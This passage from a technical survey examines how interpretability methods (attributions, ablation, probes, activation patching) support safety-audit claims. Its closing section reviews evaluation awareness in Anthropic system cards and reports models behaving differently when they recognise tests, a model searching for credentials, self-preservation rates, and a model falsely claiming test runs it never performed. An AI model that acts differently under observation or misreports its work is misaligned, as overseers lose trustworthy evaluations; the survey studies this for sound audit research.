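where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activation over the 2,000 scored sentences, and $b_j$ is its average over 100 baseline sentences. Both groups are random samples from the same collection of reviews. The difference $\bar x_j - b_j$ is therefore only sampling error, and it can be positive or negative. A feature that pushes the probe towards "positive" can end up with a negative average score because of which 100 sentences served as the baseline.

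The weight $w_j$ alone does not have this problem, which would explain why it predicted direction at 0.41 while scores built from it predicted nothing.

Sampling error may also have inflated the agreement between the methods. All three compared the same sentences with the same 100 baseline sentences, so anything unusual about that baseline sample affected all of them. Repeating the analysis with several baseline samples would show how much of the 0.42 to 0.80 agreement depends on the sample.

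Scores for individual sentences avoid the cancellation, and they predicted the direction of ablation effects better than the averaged scores did. Among features active in a sentence, their correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, against −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores did better on the size of the effects for the neural probe, at 0.37 against 0.08. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore recommend testing size and direction separately.

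#### Inserted and deleted words

Real reviews aren't labelled with the features that should score highly, so the researchers also made pairs of sentences with a known difference. They made some pairs by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and others by deleting the only word that expressed a sentiment. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones.

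The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, barely better than chance. GPT-2's preference had moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs, though. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

Two details of the design may also have contributed. The attributions were computed on the edited sentence, where a deleted word's features are probably inactive and so contribute little. They also covered only the last token, and an inserted word was always near the end, while a deleted word could be anywhere. The averaged scores, which contain nothing specific to a sentence, had the same AUROC of 0.792 on insertions, so success on insertions did not depend on explaining the individual sentence. Even when a sentence has low scores, a missing word may have changed the answer.

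The study covers one small model, one layer, one set of features and one task, so its correlations may not hold elsewhere. A more general problem is that all three methods explained the probe, so agreement between them could not show whether GPT-2 used the same features.

### How much a second method adds

Suppose two methods each give the right answer 70% of the time to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model relies on neighbourhood. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. They agree in 58% of cases, and when they agree they are right with probability

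$$\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09} \approx 84\%.$$

Suppose a gradient attribution method and an information-theoretic measure are each right 70% of the time about what a model uses. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time, so adding the second method increases our confidence without giving us any more evidence.

Cases in between follow a simple rule. Because each method is right 70% of the time, the probability that both are right always exceeds the probability that both are wrong by 0.4. If the methods agree with probability $A$, their accuracy when they agree is therefore

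$$\frac12 + \frac{0.2}{A}.$$

| How often the methods agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|
| 58% (independent errors) | 84% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 70% |

Frequent agreement between two mediocre methods suggests that they share errors, but two excellent methods would also agree often. An auditor can't tell these cases apart from the agreement rate alone, and so has to measure accuracy separately, for example on models with planted cues.

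The answer also depends on how common reliance is. Suppose one model in ten relies on the feature, and each method is right 70% of the time whether or not the model does. After two independent "yes" results, the probability of reliance is $0.049/(0.049+0.081)$, or 38%. If the methods make the same errors, it is 21%. Two independent "no" results raise the probability that the model does not rely on the feature from 90% to 98%, or to 95% if the errors are shared.

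*WISCA* (2025) merges the attributions of several methods into one consensus score, using weights that account for how reliable each prediction is. Averaging reduces errors that are independent across methods, but not errors the methods share. If three of the four methods in a consensus use gradients with the same baseline, a mistake caused by that baseline is counted three times.

### Which methods share their errors

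*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) helps to identify the overlaps between these methods. It proves that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network around one input, but differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the fit. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad match the network's gradients on slightly noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input and integrated gradients match them on scaled-down copies. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion match the network's outputs on copies with some features removed.

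These groups explain much of what Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups agreed poorly. Han and colleagues also prove that a linear explanation accurate in one neighbourhood must fail in some other neighbourhood, unless the network is linear. Two methods from the same group can therefore agree closely and both be wrong about the kind of change an auditor has in mind.

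Methods with similar names can rely on different computations. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared methods on DistilBERT, a small transformer, across five text datasets. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.39 to 0.55 with Grad-SHAP, but only 0.04 to 0.17 with Deep-SHAP. The methods agreed when they shared a computation, and sharing a theoretical goal did not help much.

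Neely and colleagues objected to a practice they call "agreement as evaluation". Other researchers had used this practice to reject attention weights as explanations, because the weights correlated poorly with gradient times input and with the effect of leaving out single words. Neely had argued in an earlier paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), that such correlations are an objective test only when the true ranking is known.

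The table extends the comparison to the other families of measures.

| Methods | What they share | An error they can make together |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | slopes close to the input | missing a feature where the output is flat |
| Integrated gradients and gradient times input | baseline | giving zero to a feature that equals its baseline |
| LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion | replacement values | trusting the model's behaviour on impossible inputs |
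| Gradient and single ablation | other components stay fixed | missing two components that back each other up |
| Mutual information and probes | association only | crediting information the model ignores |
| Mutual information and conditional Shapley values | correlations in the data | crediting an unread copy of a feature |

Probes and ablation have much less in common. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), probes go wrong because information can be present without being used, while perturbation methods go wrong because they put the model in states that never occurred in training. Gradients go wrong because they measure smaller changes than people usually care about. A backup component can mislead both gradients and ablation, but a flat spot misleads only gradients, and an unrealistic replacement value misleads only ablation.

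*Position* (2026) argues that anyone who makes a causal claim about a network's internals should list the assumptions behind it and test at least one. Comparing these lists would make it easier for auditors to find assumptions that two methods share.

Even when methods have separate errors, an auditor who trusts only the results they agree on can miss features the model uses. In the copied-feature example, requiring mutual information and ablation to agree correctly excludes the unread copy, because ablating it doesn't change the model's output. In the exclusive-or example, the same rule would lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses neither bit, because neither is informative alone.

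### Different tests, different questions

Even when very different tests agree, they may support a narrower claim than a researcher wants to make. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines attention heads that matter for simple calculations in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The clearest case is a set of five heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses to add and subtract clock times.

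Three kinds of evidence pointed to these heads. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.9 nats, but by at most 0.5 nats on other kinds of prompt. Probes could identify the kind of task in the prompt from these heads. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt reversed 82% of the effect of removing it.

The three earlier tests showed that the head matters and that its activations are informative, but none of them tested what it contributes. Quirke tested whether the head carries the instruction to add or subtract by moving its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21 nats, but it rose by 1.34 nats in a control where both prompts required the same operation. The activation was therefore carrying general context, not the instruction to add.

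The negative result is limited because Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. Also, although the method detected transferable instructions in other settings, it could still miss any in these attention heads.

### Choosing a referee

When an auditor's methods conflict, the auditor can compare each one with the measured effects of interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, scores attributions by their correlation with these effects and by the average size of their errors. But more than one intervention may be reasonable, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

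Suppose a classifier gives a film review a score of 1 if it contains both "not" and "boring". Any other review scores 0.6 if it contains "fun" and 0 if it doesn't. The review "fun, not boring" therefore scores 1. One explanation names "fun" as the most important word, and another names "not".

| Test | "fun" | "not" | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with only this word kept | 0.6 | 0 | "fun" |
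| Drop in score when this word is deleted | 0 | 0.4 | "not" |

Keeping a word tests whether it is enough to support the classification, and deleting it tests whether the score depends on it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test. If the auditor wants to know whether the score would change without a word, the deletion test applies, and "not" is the better answer no matter how many methods agree on "fun".

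## Which measure supports which safety claim

An auditor has to choose a test that suits the claim. Most claims in safety reports take one of four forms: the model relies on X, the model does not rely on X, the model represents X, or X explains most of a behaviour. Here and in the table, X can be an input feature, a component or a property such as gender.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute or undercut it | What misleads |
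|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on X | a change to X alone that changes the output | equally large effects from unrelated changes | probes, mutual information, conditional Shapley values |
| The model does not rely on X | no change in output across inputs, values and combinations of parts | one clean counterexample | a zero from one component, baseline or input |
| The model represents X | a probe that predicts X on new data better than the same probe on the raw input | a probe score that the raw input can explain | gradients and ablation, which can be zero for stored but unused information |
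| X explains most of this behaviour | the behaviour survives with X alone and fails without it | the same behaviour without X | learned patches, and scores that add up to 100% by construction |

If an auditor edits only the neighbourhood column and one applicant's decision flips, that proves the lending model relies on neighbourhood. The auditor should also report how many applicants' decisions flip, because one case doesn't show how often this happens. A property represented inside a network, such as gender, is harder to test because nobody can edit it as a single number. The intervention has to change that property and little else, and many of the problems with ablation and patching come from failing to do this.

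### Why the negative claim is hardest

"The model does not rely on X" covers every input, every value of X and every state of the rest of the network. Each of these three small models relies on $a$, yet a reasonable test finds no effect:

| Output | Test | Result | Change that reveals the reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | lower $a$ from 1 to 0 while $b=2$ | output stays at 2 | lower $a$ while $b=0$ |
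| $a\times b$ | change $a$ while $b=0$ | output stays at 0 | change $a$ while $b=1$ |
| 1 if $a>10$, otherwise 0 | vary $a$ between 0 and 5 | output stays at 0 | raise $a$ to 11 |

The test misses a backup route in $\max(a,b)$, an interaction in $a\times b$, and an untested value in the last model. Gradients and zero-baseline integrated gradients are also zero at every point tested, so they would only seem to confirm the result.

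Testing components in combination finds some backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

It helps to intervene at a point that every route from input to output passes through. Editing an input column, for example, changes everything the network computes from it, so no internal backup can mask the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe an equivalent inside a transformer, where replacing the activations at every position of one layer has the same effect as replacing the whole input, provided the two inputs have the same length and their positions line up. Replacing the activations at only one position isn't guaranteed to have that effect, because later layers can still read the other positions.

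An auditor can also limit the claim to a population and sample from it. Suppose the auditor changes the neighbourhood listed for 3,000 randomly chosen applicants and no decision changes. If the edit changed the decision for one applicant in 1,000, the chance of seeing no changes would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that this edit changes fewer than about one decision in 1,000. The result doesn't cover other edits, or applicants unlike those in the sample. A developer can train a model so that explanations hide what it relies on.

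### Querying the model many times

Bilodeau and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem showing that some attribution methods can't establish local sensitivity, and they suggest querying the model directly. The auditor sets the feature to random values within a range of width $\delta$ and records the output. This method's guarantee assumes that the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature.

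Suppose that a model which ignores the feature never moves from its starting output, while a model which relies on it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range. The output can't jump, so it must also differ from its starting value for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of that point. A random query lands in this stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. The probability that at least one of $n$ queries does so is

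$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

There are no false alarms, because changing a feature that the model ignores never changes its output. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five queries find it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can act jointly. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance per query is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of 90%.

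The formula is slightly optimistic, because it assumes the whole stretch lies inside the range. If the output changes only near the end of the range, half of the stretch falls outside it, and five queries find the change 67% of the time. With ten features, a change confined to one corner of the range would take about 1,000 times as many queries to find. For a single feature, choosing the points works better than drawing them at random. In this example, queries at 0.019, 0.037 and 0.05 would catch every model that moves by 0.01.

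The larger problem is that auditors rarely know $L$, the limit on how fast the output can change, for a big network. If $L$ is 100 instead of 1, five queries find the change only 2% of the time, and finding it 90% of the time takes 575 queries. A null result is therefore only as reliable as the assumed value of $L$. Words also don't vary along a continuous range, so auditors have to use sampling for text.

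### Replacement values and unnatural activations

Other measures are usually checked against ablation, but the result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing activation. Suppose a component always outputs 5, and the network adds this to another component's output. Replacing the 5 with zero lowers every sum by 5, even though the component doesn't respond to the input. Replacing it with the component's mean, which is also 5, changes nothing. Li and Subramani called zero an arbitrary value for this reason and repeated their main experiments with the average activation on contrasting prompts.

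*Optimal ablation for interpretability* replaces a component's activation with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. No other method that cuts the component off from the input can produce a smaller rise in loss. If the loss still rises, the model's performance depends on how the component varies with the input. If the loss doesn't rise, the model may still use the component, as in the earlier model with a sign error, $2x_1 - x_2$, where fixing $x_2$ lowered the loss.

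A replacement can also put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Suppose an activation is −1 on half of inputs and 1 on the rest, and a later neuron fires only when that activation is between −0.5 and 0.5. The neuron is inactive on every real input, but mean ablation sets the activation to 0 and makes the neuron fire. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but influences behaviour under an intervention. Resampling avoids the value 0 in this example, but it can still combine activations that never occur together.

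### Compensation after a removal

Ablation can also understate a component's role because other components may compensate for its removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text by comparing each attention head's direct contribution to the next token's score with the change in that score after resampling the head. If a head contributes 2 points directly but the score falls by only 0.5, later components have added back the other 1.5. This happened for many heads in later layers, but the compensation was incomplete, so resampling a head usually still had a small, noticeable effect.

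*The Hydra Effect* found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout is not the only cause. It also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely next word. If they lower it less after an ablation, the score partly recovers even though no backup component has computed the answer.

Researchers can detect compensation by measuring a component's direct contribution as well as the final change in output, and by removing the component and its suspected backups together. But joint removal takes the network further from its normal states, so a large effect from joint removal needs its own controls.

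### Patches that work through dormant pathways

The errors so far mostly concern whole components. To look for a concept inside a component, researchers often patch only a single direction in its activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to carry the concept.

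Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but changing it would affect the output. Only $h_3$ carries the signal.

Now suppose we run the network on $x=0$ and patch in the activation from $x=1$, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden state changes from $(0,0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and the output becomes 1, as it would for $x=1$, even though $h_3$ hasn't changed. The patch used the difference in $h_1$, which the network doesn't use, to push $h_2$ to a value it never normally takes.

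#### The illusion in a language model

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the names task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. They applied it to an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, and to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

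| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP layer, the disconnected part of the learned direction is what the layer's output weights erase. It has no effect alone, but removing it eliminates most of the direction's effect, as in the three-unit network. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part makes little difference. The residual stream direction also closely matches the one that later attention heads read, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

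Testing on new inputs didn't expose the problem, because the MLP direction still had an effect when Makelov and colleagues used sentences with different names, objects and templates. Its effect was therefore not just overfitting. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Directions for factual recall behaved the same way. A patch could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole layer.

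Researchers dispute how to interpret these results. In the three-unit network, a different choice of coordinates would make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. That is harder to argue for a real MLP layer, where the output weights determine which directions can't affect later layers. The layer might also have two real routes that normally cancel, so that patching everything hides both. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because, by their argument, an "illusory" direction should exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

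#### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general account of learned patches. They prove that, to a first-order approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the three-unit network, which is linear, this is exact:

| Direction patched | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | +1 |
| $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | −1 |
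| $(0,0,1)$ | +1 |
| All three | +1 |

Patching one direction can therefore change the output more than patching the whole activation, if the other directions have the opposite effect. Training for the largest possible effect favours such directions. In this network, the direction with the largest effect changes the output by about 2.1, roughly twice as much as patching the whole activation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz looked at 4,630 places in six small language models where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Using DAS trained in the usual way, they found an effect at 4,300 of them. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, so the training objective was largely responsible for it.

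They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation next to every learned effect. On a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 86% of the effect of changing the whole input, but patching the entire activation there produced 10%. The learned result alone would greatly exaggerate how much the model relies on that location.

This check can't prove the negative claim, because a backup elsewhere could also make the whole activation appear unimportant. It also can't identify the illusion from size alone, because in the GPT-2 table the residual-stream direction that seems to be real also has a larger effect than the whole activation.

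#### Planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models to create a known right answer. The pathways were silent on every benchmark prompt. When they were present during DAS training, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a gender task worked mainly through them. DAS still succeeded when Liu kept it away from the directions the model actually used.

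Liu tests for such cases by looking for abnormal activity in later parts of the network. The test separated successes that used the wrong mechanism from other successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, provided the pathway produced unusual activity in individual units. The experiment shows that learned patches will exploit hidden pathways, but it can't show how common natural pathways are because the ones it used were planted.

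### Defences and what they miss

No single control covers all of these errors:

| Defence | What it can catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several replacement values | an effect peculiar to zero or to the mean | every value may be unnatural |
| Joint ablation | backups among the removed components | backups that remain |
| Random directions or features | damage that any similar change would cause | overlap with a related concept |
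| New inputs | overfitting to the original examples | dormant pathways |
| Patching the whole activation | exaggerated effects of learned directions | cancellation, and backups elsewhere |

The truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows what some of these controls add. They chose features using half of their statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's gradient flipped 12.2% of answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. In their main tests, the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips there did not come from garbled output.

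The random control could be stricter. It matches the number of features removed, but most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing random ones changes very little. Random changes to the activations of the same size would better show whether the choice of features matters. The comparison with probe-only features is stricter, and the difference there is much smaller.

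### Representing something, and explaining most of a behaviour

The claim that a model represents X means that X can be decoded from the model's activations. A probe score therefore supports the claim if the raw input can't explain that score, and an ablation with no effect can't refute it.

The claim "X explains most of this behaviour" assigns X a share of the behaviour, but shares are ambiguous when components interact. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1. If the output is $a\times b$, setting either to 0 removes 100% of it, so the shares add up to 200%. If the output is $\max(a,b)$, setting either to 0 has no effect, so the shares add up to zero. Shapley values give each component half in both cases, which makes the total 100% but doesn't show whether the components need each other or can replace each other.

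An auditor therefore has to report both what happens when only X remains and what happens when only X is missing. Both tests need new prompts and a measure of the full behaviour. A score above 100%, which some learned directions get, means that the patch changed the behaviour more strongly than the reference did, so the score can't be read as a share of the behaviour.

### Evaluation awareness in system cards

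Some of the most prominent recent claims of this kind concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its test results may not carry over to real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

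Developers report such findings in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Four cards from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rest on different evidence:

| Model | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | the model's own words | many explicit mentions of being tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | decoding, then intervention | awareness in 7.6% of test turns; modest effects on some behaviours |
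| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | internal representations and behaviour | tests largely distinguishable from real use; modest behavioural effects so far |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | decoding | cases of awareness that the model never mentioned |

As Anthropic describes them, none of these findings uses gradients. The Haiku passage, which Willison (2025) quotes, also involves no decoding or intervention. In scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, the model often said it was being tested. Anthropic inferred that the model was probably also aware of being tested when it didn't say so, and withheld the full results because they might not represent real behaviour. This cautious decision didn't require evidence that awareness had changed the model's behaviour.

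#### Decoding and intervention in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a tool that turns Claude Mythos Preview's activations into written descriptions, then looked for mentions of a test in both the descriptions and the model's own text. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, it found signs of awareness in 7.6% of audit turns and unclear signs in another 9.4%. It found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions. The contrast suggests that the tool detects something about tests, although the audits and coding sessions also differ in subject. A separate probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

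Anthropic then tested reliance by taking an earlier version of the model and inhibiting directions associated with being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. This modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

This is better evidence of reliance than decoding alone, but the directions may encode more than awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that an awareness direction can overlap with one that controls refusal. Inhibiting the awareness direction could then make a model more cooperative with harmful requests even if awareness played no part. The behaviours that increased in Mythos Preview were ones that refusal would normally prevent, so this explanation needs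 to be ruled out.

A related concept is a better control here than a random direction. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with features for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, and with features for scheming. Both raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Someone who tested only the scheming features could easily have concluded that scheming had a special link to evaluation awareness.

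Testing only one steering strength can also mislead. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a computer for login credentials. Anthropic found that both increasing and decreasing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made this search less common. The model pursued its task by ordinary means when the feature was decreased but refused more often when it was increased, a difference that would not show up in a count of credential searches alone.

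#### What small steering effects can establish

The limited effects on deception and self-preservation don't show that those behaviours are independent of awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model whose output contains a special marker more often when the prompt frames the situation as a test. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Steering its activations had less effect than this simpler change to the prompt, so steering can understate how much a behaviour depends on awareness.

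*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed its rate of self-preserving answers, while increasing awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppression may have had little effect because the model mentioned awareness in only 0.8% of its unsteered answers, so there may have been little to suppress. The behaviour could still depend on awareness in situations that produce more of it.

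Awareness may not be one quantity either. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with potentially harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of ability than when it treated them as tests of safety. They then inserted such reasoning into responses that had shown no awareness, and 10 of 11 insertions shifted compliance in the predicted direction. An intervention could therefore reduce total mentions of testing without affecting the kind that matters for safety.

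#### Later system cards

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. But it also reports that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour, which is a finding about what the model relies on rather than what it represents.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies decoding to individual transcripts. A Claude-based investigator went through transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning and read written descriptions of the model's activations, looking for content that the model hadn't expressed. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot of the model.

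In one case, the model claimed that its new game strategy had won in test runs, but the descriptions of its activations indicated that it had never run them. The model had no way to run code, which independently confirms that the claim was false and makes this decoded result more credible than most. In another case, the model behaved well while supporting a dependent user over many simulated months, but the descriptions referred to a graded exercise.

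Anthropic groups the second case with others in which the model acted as if a hidden grader were checking its work. Much later in that conversation, the model's visible reasoning briefly considered whether the scenario was a role-play or a consistency test. The decoded text supports the claim that the model represented the conversation as a test, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on that representation to behave well. To test this reliance, researchers would have to remove the representation at that point in the conversation, compare the result with equally large changes to refusal and other related directions, and check whether the advice to the user changed.
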